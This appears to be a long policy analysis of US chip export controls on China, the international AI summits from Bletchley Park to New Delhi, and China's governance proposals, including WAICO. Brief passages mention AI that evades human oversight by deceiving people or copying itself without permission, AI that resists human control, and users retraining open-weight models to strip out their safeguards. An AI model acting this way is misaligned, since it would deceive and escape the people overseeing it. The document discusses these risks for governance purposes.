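On 16 November 2026, as Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, the administration next tightened the controls with a rule on remote access to chips, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres in other countries, which the rules on physical exports did not clearly cover. Early that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers and that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

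BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give a Chinese-owned company a significant volume of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, which about 760 H200s would reach. Data centres already providing that much have 90 days to get a licence. Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, unless the chips are for American companies. The BIS rule also formally abolished the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

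### Military threat or containment

Since 2022, American officials have given much the same two reasons for the controls, which are to keep advanced chips from helping China's military and to preserve an American lead. The January 2026 rule, which loosened the controls, still referred to the need to maintain "technological superiority". The November rule lists dangers that could come from a hostile government using AI that works as intended, such as better weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation, but it does not list loss of control over AI.

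The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay against the controls, traces the idea of restricting chips partly to AI safety research, including a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. The researchers saw limits on hardware as a way to keep anyone from obtaining dangerous AI systems. According to the essay, the focus narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, then made advanced computing a matter of national security. If this history is right, people who saw AI as a danger to humanity proposed a tool that the government later adopted to serve national interests.

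The essay also disputes the military reason. It argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies and that no Chinese military organisation would trust its secrets to a rented data centre abroad. The second point is plausible, but the first is weaker because civilian companies also trained the models that the Pentagon is putting on its classified networks.

The Chinese government describes the controls as containment. After the November rule, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the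 rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed.

The American and Chinese descriptions of the controls are more similar than they seem. A policy of staying ahead in the technology both governments consider most important is bound to hold China back, whatever the motive. Concern about military use would justify controls on some customers and uses, but keeping a lead requires controls on nearly all of them.

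### China's countermeasures

China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in electric motors and guided missiles. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them, mainly in response to Trump's new tariffs. The requirement forced some carmakers to stop production and showed that China, too, had a chokepoint. In October 2025 China announced much broader restrictions, shortly after BIS had extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, and each side suspended its new measure for a year.

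China has also pressed its companies to buy Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese manufacturers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, while the government pushed data centres to use them. By July 2026, Forkast put Nvidia's share in China at 8 percent.

In May 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government then held up the imports. Deliveries had begun by mid-July, but only in very small numbers, according to an American official cited in Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing was approving imports case by case. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

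Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it stopped shipping them without saying why.

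This is an example of the security dilemma. The United States restricted chip exports for its own safety, which led China to conclude that it could not depend on American suppliers. China now turns away chips that its companies want. An offer to resume sales does not reverse that conclusion, because Washington has shown that it can change the rules again within months.

The security dilemma explains the reversals less well. The United States blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them in July, although the balance of power had not changed. The H200 decision followed a summit and months of lobbying by Huang, and the November rule followed a scandal. Sears's emphasis on domestic politics fits these changes better. But both sides in Washington used the national framing, because they were arguing about how best to beat China. Supporters of sales wanted China to depend on American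 technology, while opponents wanted it to have less of that technology.

### What the controls have achieved

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Everyone else, including every Chinese company, owned the remaining 29 percent. The export controls do not fully explain this lead, because the American companies also spent enormous sums.

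These figures measure who owns chips, not who uses them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, the totals for China leave out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but thinks it would take millions to come close to the American total. Renting may matter more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as an easy alternative for companies that cannot buy chips directly. The November rule was meant to prevent such access, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

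The best sign that the controls work comes from manufacturing. The venture capital firm Wing, in *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, estimates that a shortage of Chinese high-bandwidth memory limits production in 2026 to between 250,000 and 300,000 chips of the class of Huawei's 910C. This is an investor's estimate, but high-bandwidth memory is the component that BIS restricted in December 2024. At least twice as many H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, and each is more powerful than a 910C, so China's own government is currently keeping out more computing power than these Chinese chips will add in a year.

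The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Wing judges that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, scores about as well on benchmarks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and costs roughly a twelfth as much. OpenAI has released stronger models since, and as of December 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones.

Critics of the controls take this as proof that they have failed. Supporters reply that Chinese developers would be closer still if they could buy all the chips they wanted. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor with unlimited computing power, according to The Cairo Review. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so the small gap does not show whether they worked. The computing shortage may also limit, for example, how many customers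 a Chinese company can serve or how many experiments its researchers can run.

Even by Aschenbrenner's estimates, a lead of some months does little for safety. A lead of any length helps only if the companies ahead use it to slow down, and the export rules do not require them to.

### Leverage or an obstacle to agreement

Supporters think the controls could eventually make an agreement more likely. The Cairo Review quotes their hope that adversaries will end up "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". The United States could offer China looser chip controls, which were among Xi's main requests when he visited Washington in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Since China is itself blocking the H200, Xi may want better chips or the machines to make them.

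So far, Washington has not used its leverage over chip exports to require China to do anything about AI safety. When it allowed sales to China, it took a share of Nvidia's revenue from the H20 and imposed a tariff on the H200.

The controls also have a problem as leverage, because they make an agreement more attractive to the country that is behind but less attractive to the country that is ahead, and an agreement needs both. In the earlier example of the security dilemma, a country that values racing alone at 5 never does better by showing restraint, however much it trusts its rival. Suppose the controls convince China that it would probably lose, so that racing alone is worth only 3 to it. Restraint then makes sense for China if it thinks American restraint is more than two thirds likely. But the controls also make the United States more confident of winning, so it still values racing alone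 at 5 or more and does no better by showing restraint.

Opponents of the controls say they make every American safety proposal look like a way to deny China technology. The Cairo Review claims that American policy has "blocked" progress towards an international system for AI safety. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of the chip controls.

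The controls have not blocked all cooperation between the two countries on AI risk. China signed the Bletchley declaration about two weeks after the Biden administration announced the stricter rule of October 2023. Xi and Biden made their statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, when the controls had been in force for two years. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed guardrails for AI on the day the remote-access rule took effect. Still, American officials seem to worry that the controls damage relations with China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

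Those agreements required little of either side, so suspicion did little to hinder them. Binding limits would need checks on compliance, and some of the tools for enforcing export controls might later help with those. One Senate bill would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, and the November rule requires foreign data centres to identify their customers. But China has already treated tracking as a threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

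As long as the United States is trying to reduce China's computing power, Chinese officials have good reason to hide how much they have. If China declared where its advanced chips were, American officials could use the list to find smuggled chips and the companies that supplied them. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to refuse inspectors in 1946, because the Americans could also have used a survey of its atomic industry to choose bombing targets.

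## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The American export controls were a year old when Britain invited both the United States and China to a summit on the dangers of AI. It was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Each ended with a text that governments could endorse or refuse, so the series is a good record of what they were willing to endorse. The table covers the most widely endorsed text from each summit.

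| Summit | Endorsed by | United States | China | Britain | Gravest danger in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | "Severe risks", including AI that evades human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | Risks to "information integrity" |
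| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The number of countries tripled while the danger disappeared from the text.

### Bletchley Park: a danger without duties

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) deals mainly with "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the time. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Deliberate harm includes cyberattacks and the misuse of biotechnology, while unintentional harm includes loss of control, which the declaration describes more mildly as problems in keeping AI aligned with what humans want.

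Both Washington and Beijing could accept the Bletchley declaration because it did not require them to give anything up. The signatories resolved to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again. The declaration allows twice for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and it commits governments to act only "as appropriate". No country had to test a model, report what its companies were training or slow anything down. In 1946, by contrast, the Soviet Union had to consider giving up a bomb programme, and the United States its bombs. At Bletchley a government could endorse the idea that AI was a matter for humanity and carry on with its national policy, as the United States did with its chip controls.

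On the second day a smaller group discussed how governments might test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as participants, along with companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. China was not on the list, so the most practical part of the first summit left out one of the two countries that mattered most.

### Seoul: the most specific promises

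Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces its texts, which describe the dangers of AI in more detail than those of any other summit in the series. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it helped terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

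The ministers also planned to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Agreeing on thresholds would not have bound any country, but it would have been a necessary step towards a binding rule.

China sent officials, scholars and company representatives to Seoul, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. The declaration referred to democratic values, which would have been awkward for Beijing, but the statement did not. China may have objected more to the texts' detail than to that reference. On military AI, too, it endorsed a general declaration in 2023 and declined a more specific one in 2024.

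The strongest promises came from companies. Sixteen of them signed the commitments that appear in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, and to do the following:

1. assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
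2. set thresholds beyond which it would consider the risk intolerable;
3. explain which safeguards would keep the risk below them;
4. refrain from developing or deploying the model at all if no safeguards could do so.

Suppose a company decides that none of its models may guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. It tests a new model and finds that the model can do this, so it adds filters and tests again. If the model still gives useful help, the company has promised not to release it and, in an extreme case, to stop developing it.

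This last step is nominally a limit on advanced AI, and no government has accepted anything comparable. But the company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the results. It can also change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details. There is no penalty for breaking the promise, so a company that expected a competitor to overtake it would have to enforce the limit against itself. The governments' thresholds could have supplied an outside standard, but the Paris statement contains none.

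### Paris: opportunity instead of safety

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce 109 billion euros of private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a 200-billion-euro fund for Europe.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the organisers had removed almost all discussion of risk. The opening speech treated existential risk as science fiction. Researchers and companies presented their work on security threats in hotels around the city because the official programme had no place for it.

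Participants came from more than 100 countries. The statement, in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), promised a platform for AI in the public interest, an observatory to study AI's energy use, and other observatories to study its effects on jobs. It commended the two earlier summits for their work on safety and did not mention catastrophic harm.

Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* welcomed the turn from existential threats to human rights, sustainability and the future of work, which are the concerns most governments have about AI today. This defence of Paris is weaker because the summit did not deal with those concerns seriously. Ó hÉigeartaigh found the discussion of present harms muted as well.

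US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). He also warned other countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states, apparently meaning China. The threats he described were to American industry and other countries' independence.

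The United States then refused to sign. An official from a country that did sign attributed the refusal to the wording about multilateralism, according to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. Others suspected that the administration disliked the references to inclusion. *The Times* reported during the summit that American officials had wanted no mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The final text omits existential risk but mentions the other two, so the United States seems to have refused a text that already lacked the kind of safety language Vance mocked.

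Washington found the statement too strong, but Britain's explanation implied that it was too weak. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain might have been defending the legacy of Bletchley. The Oxford institute thought Britain was siding with the United States, which Downing Street denied. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told the BBC it was hard to tell what in the statement the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

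A year later, Britain and the United States both signed the New Delhi declaration, which contains less about global governance than the Paris statement and nothing about national security. This makes Britain's explanation for not signing the Paris statement harder to believe.

### New Delhi: agreement on almost nothing

India called its event the AI Impact Summit. Heads of state and company leaders attended. The organisers published the declaration two days after the leaders' part of the summit ended, with endorsements from the United States, China, Britain and Russia. The text, reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), deals mostly with access to AI, skills and economic growth. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions risk or safety.

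One passage in the New Delhi text looks like a weaker version of one from Bletchley. In 2023 governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of potential risks. In 2026 they agreed that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important. The New Delhi text still says that humanity will share AI's benefits, but it mentions no threat to humanity.

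The New Delhi Declaration moved towards the American position, which had not softened since Paris. It dropped the references to the United Nations and to international governance, and added respect for national sovereignty and for industry-led measures. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI. He urged countries to build their own systems on American technology (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). During the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains that aims to counter China.

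Many of the other governments feared instead that they would depend on foreign powers for AI. Nolan writes that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, told delegates that every government and hospital needed its own access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". Mensch was worried that a foreign supplier would cut off a service, whereas the scientists who warn about loss of control worry that nobody will be able to switch an AI off. His concern also treats AI as a matter for nations, with the United States as a possible danger alongside China.

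The companies' new commitments were also much weaker than those made in Seoul. They agreed to publish anonymous statistics on how people use AI, and to test their models better in languages that developers have neglected. These steps are useful, but they could not stop a dangerous model. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, said that people had discussed loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but the official results included none of this. The summit made more progress on investment, with India's electronics minister expecting more than 200 billion dollars over two years.

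Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Geneva theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and one of the summit's two priorities includes safe use. The delegate in charge is Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist and former head of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which may help the scientific side of the summit. Britain has taken its concern about human control to the G20, where it will seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027.

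### The report and the institutes

Two products of the Bletchley summit have continued even though the summits have changed subject. One is a regular scientific assessment of AI's capabilities and risks, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared at the Seoul summit and the first full one shortly before the Paris summit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each named a member of its advisory panel, but the experts had full control over the content.

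China backed the International AI Safety Report 2026, but the United States, which had backed the first report, did not. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the report contains no specific policy recommendations. This makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to support, but it also lets a government endorse the science without acting on it. The UN has since created its own scientific panel.

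A group of government institutes that test AI models has also survived. Britain founded the first at the time of the Bletchley summit, where the United States announced its own. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU said they aimed to link such institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

The network and its British and American members have since dropped "safety" from their names. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, focusing more on crime and national security and not on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included examining foreign AI systems for security threats and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,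 Evaluation and Science.

The new names matter less in Britain than in the United States. The British institute still studies loss of control and tests leading models, and "security" covers most of the risks that frightened people at Bletchley. The American centre also tests advanced models, but part of its job is now to help American companies compete. In 2026 the network remains a place for specialists to compare methods. It cannot make a company hand over a model, and China is not a member. It has set up its own association of testing bodies in Beijing and Shanghai, so China and the United States, the two countries that most need to trust each other's tests, are developing them separately.

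### Doubt about the danger, or a preference for growth

A simple explanation for why France and India moved the summits' focus away from AI risk is that governments doubted the danger or cared less about it than about growth. Rivalry between the United States and China does not easily explain the shift, because neither France nor India was close to winning a race to superintelligence or had to fear that restraint would let the other win one.

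The Paris organisers' talk of science fiction is direct evidence that they doubted the risks, but this doubt did not come from weaker evidence. The 2026 report found that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that methods for managing them were improving but still insufficient. The declaration issued two weeks later did not mention risk. If leaders had been waiting for better evidence, the summit texts should have put more emphasis on risk over time.

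Britain's government believed the warning but still put growth first. Around the time of the Paris summit, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic" and something to avoid at all costs. The government also kept funding research on the problem, which suggests it took the danger seriously. It had promised AI legislation, but Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, judges that it has concentrated instead on attracting American investment and aligning its rules for business more closely with those of the United States.

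Growth and rivalry overlap somewhat as motives, since von der Leyen justified cutting red tape partly by saying that Europe could fall behind the United States and China. But a European government that fears falling behind is mostly afraid of becoming poorer and more dependent, and does not expect to be conquered. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, this would count as low enmity, and a country with low enmity should be fairly willing to give up speed for safety. European governments were less willing to do so in 2025 than in 2023, which suggests that their beliefs about the danger, or about the value of growth, had changed more than their fear of rivals had.

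The summits also drifted away from safety because each host chose its own subject, and Britain was unusually concerned about extreme risks. The series had no secretariat or permanent agenda, so its focus could change without governments deciding at any meeting to abandon safety.

The American change fits Sears's theory better. Washington endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts under Biden and refused the Paris one three weeks after Trump took office. Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back, a week before a cheap and capable new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly wiped 17 percent off Nvidia's share price. Someone who favours the security dilemma could say that the model made the balance of power suddenly look different, but the leader's beliefs and the interests around him had changed before the shares fell.

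### Chatham House's argument

Chatham House thinks better summits would not have solved the problem, because the distribution of power over AI makes binding rules close to impossible, whatever governments say about risk. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no reason to accept foreign constraints on them. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' models and training methods. Other countries mostly want access to the technology and are reluctant to annoy the two that supply it.

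Private companies, rather than diplomats or regulators, make most of the important decisions because they build the models. These companies profit from speed and secrecy, and they have far more money and expertise than the officials who might supervise them. Chatham House cites estimates that the largest data-centre operators would spend $527 billion in 2026, while the EU set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act. Officials who want to know what a new model can do usually depend on the developer's tests or need its permission to run others.

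This explains well why the summits never produced binding rules, but less well why the voluntary texts became weaker. A few companies in two countries already dominated advanced AI in November 2023, when governments were willing to warn of catastrophe and the companies were about to promise not to build models they could not make safe. That dominance has changed little since, so it cannot be the main cause of the weaker texts.

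Concentration gives Washington and Beijing an effective veto, but it could also make an agreement easier. If both governments wanted limits, they would have only a few dozen companies to supervise, and those companies depend on chips from very few suppliers.

Chatham House argues that governments might act only after a crisis, such as AI failures that freeze financial markets or an accident showing that humans had less control than they thought. It cites Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis, after which governments accepted rules they had long resisted. It adds that crises have not reliably produced good rules, and recommends preparing institutions and technical tools in advance.

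Hiroshima fits this view poorly. The bombing was a highly visible demonstration of danger, yet talks on controlling atomic energy had failed within 18 months. After the Chernobyl explosion, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union signed. It required countries to notify one another of accidents that could have effects across borders, but it did not limit what they could build.

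## China's proposals for world AI governance

China mostly signed the vaguer texts at the AI summits and declined the detailed ones. It has also written its own proposals, in which it warns that humanity could lose control of AI and that rich countries could shut poorer ones out of the technology.

The oldest of these documents, the State Council's AI development plan of July 2017, is mainly about national strength. The government called AI a new focus of international competition. It planned to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts that industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan, about 175 billion dollars, in 2025. By that figure, China passed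 its target five years early, although officials may have widened what they count as "core". The government also wanted AI technology to move between civilian and military users, and it planned to develop laws, ethical norms and ways of assessing AI's safety by 2025.

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. In it, China called for tests and rules that vary with a system's level of risk, and supported UN discussions about "an international institution to govern AI" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). China also said that AI must always remain under human control and that every country has an equal right to develop it, whatever the country's size or social system. It opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups,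 a plain reference to the United States.

China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's AI plan, *Winning the Race*. Most of its 13 points concern infrastructure, data, energy, technical standards and training. The point on safety recommends assessing risks and sharing information about threats, but it doesn't propose limits on what anyone may build. On the same day, China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

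### The new organisation in Shanghai

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create WAICO on 16 July 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. No major Western democracy signed. At least seven more countries joined on 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, according to Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). By November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) counted 38 founding members.

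China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. China was the first member to do so, and the agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examines the agreement article by article. WAICO is supposed to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help members build skills, and encourage open-source development, in which anyone may use and adapt the software. It will also try to align members' strategies, rules and technical standards, and to connect its work with that of the United Nations. Article 3 limits this work to civilian AI.

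A Council of all the members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai supports it. Two thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council is to seek consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With the 29 original signatories as members, 20 would make a quorum and 14 votes would then be enough. A single government could not block everyone else the way Russia did in Geneva. Magliveras worries that the quorum could be too small, because if only three countries had ratified, two of them could hold a valid meeting.

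Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves, and earn income from its projects. Any country can apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day adopt binding principles without another treaty, but that seems a long way off. None of the functions in the agreement, as Magliveras describes them, involves examining a company's models, licensing a data centre or punishing anyone. Members will be legally required to pay dues, but they have accepted no duty to restrain their AI. Of the five levels of coordination, WAICO so far offers information exchange and perhaps some voluntary commitments.

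### Why developing countries want access

The Chinese case for equal access starts from a real imbalance. Qing Yuan's essay on the obstacles to global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large AI models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. China counts itself as a developing country, so the remainder includes its share, and other developing countries have even less. Qing adds that countries without computing power or data in their own languages also have little say when others write the rules.

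WAICO offers such countries practical help. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak institute CEIAS, Veronika Blablová lists Xi's promises of training, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather warning system. She thinks WAICO may mostly repackage help that China already gives country by country. But she also finds American policy confusing, with quickly changing rules on foreign access to AI models, and says China may look like the steadier partner.

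China's most valuable offer is its open-weight models, which don't depend on WAICO. Its leading developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone with enough computers can run them. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and world order, says these models cost a fraction of the price of comparable American ones to use, in some cases less than a tenth. A ministry that runs such a model on its own machines doesn't have to worry that a foreign company will switch it off.

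The foreign minister of Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, has complained that safety measures could become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan has been denied technology before. In the 1970s Canada stopped supplying its nuclear power station in Karachi, and France cancelled a contract for a plant to separate plutonium, because both suspected that Pakistan wanted a bomb. The restrictions did deny technology to a poor country, but the suspicion was also correct, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

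Some AI safety rules would hurt poorer countries more than others. A cap on the largest training runs would mainly restrict companies in the United States and China, because hardly anyone else can afford them. Laos is not about to train a model that large, though a cap might make it wait longer for better medicines or cheaper software. A ban on publishing model weights would hurt Laos much more. Chip controls can also restrict countries that threaten nobody. The American rule of November 2026, for example, requires licences for many exports to Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members of WAICO.

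The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed a similar complaint by promising access to peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. A comparable bargain on AI would be harder to design, since the same model can tutor children and find weaknesses in a power company's software. But poorer countries would have little reason to support a limit without a promise of access.

### Open models and human control

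China's proposals do not resolve the conflict between human control and open access. A government can order a company to shut down a model that runs in the company's own data centre, but no government can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Users can also train a downloaded model further to remove its safeguards.

Zhou reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with published weights, scored 84.5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Zhou rightly presents this as a success, but because the weights are published, anyone with the hardware can use a very capable tool for finding security holes. Qing describes automated AI attacks on water and power systems in several cities during 2026, and criminals who used open-source tools to mass-produce false content.

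Open publication lets independent researchers study the models and prevents any single company or government from keeping the technology to itself. These safety benefits are good reasons to publish today's models, but much weaker reasons to publish a system that might resist human control, because the first serious mistake could be impossible to undo. Chinese officials could keep their commitment to openness and still make an exception for the most dangerous models, but neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 plan includes one.

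### Is China racing to superintelligence?

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes an argument often made by people in the United States who worry about AI safety. They say America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. The argument depends on that last claim, yet many of the people who make it admit they know little about China.

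Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first.

State plans support the reading that China is not seeking a decisive advantage in AI. The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aims to put AI agents and smart devices into general use, with a target of more than 90 percent adoption by 2030. The officials who wrote it were thinking of factories, hospitals and government offices. Chinese developers have also published the weights of leading models, which makes a decisive advantage harder to gain because rivals can use them. A government in an all-out race would be unlikely to have left some 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong.

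Spending is harder to judge because nobody has a reliable total for the Chinese state and its companies. Alibaba, one of the largest investors, promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about 53 billion dollars, on computing and AI over three years. Analysts expected the largest data-centre operators, most of them American, to spend ten times that amount in 2026 alone. The gap may partly reflect what Chinese companies could buy rather than what they wanted to buy.

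The contrary evidence comes mostly from companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AI as capable as humans was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Zhipu, the Chinese company that signed the safety commitments in Seoul, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026). *Trump on superintelligence*, the ​source of that claim, also reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence.

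*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, about the pressure he works under. Liu expects AI to match or surpass his specialised programming within a year. If he slowed the work down, he writes, other companies would build the same thing and end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI and wants everyone to have cheap access to the most advanced AI. Liu is describing a race between companies, but he stays in it because he cares who wins, which is also the reason competitors cut precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

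Cai Cuihong, also of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, concedes that Chinese models still trail the best American ones. She argues that more pressure from Washington would turn China's effort to catch up into a contest over a worldwide ecosystem of open-source models, an outcome Washington would like even less.

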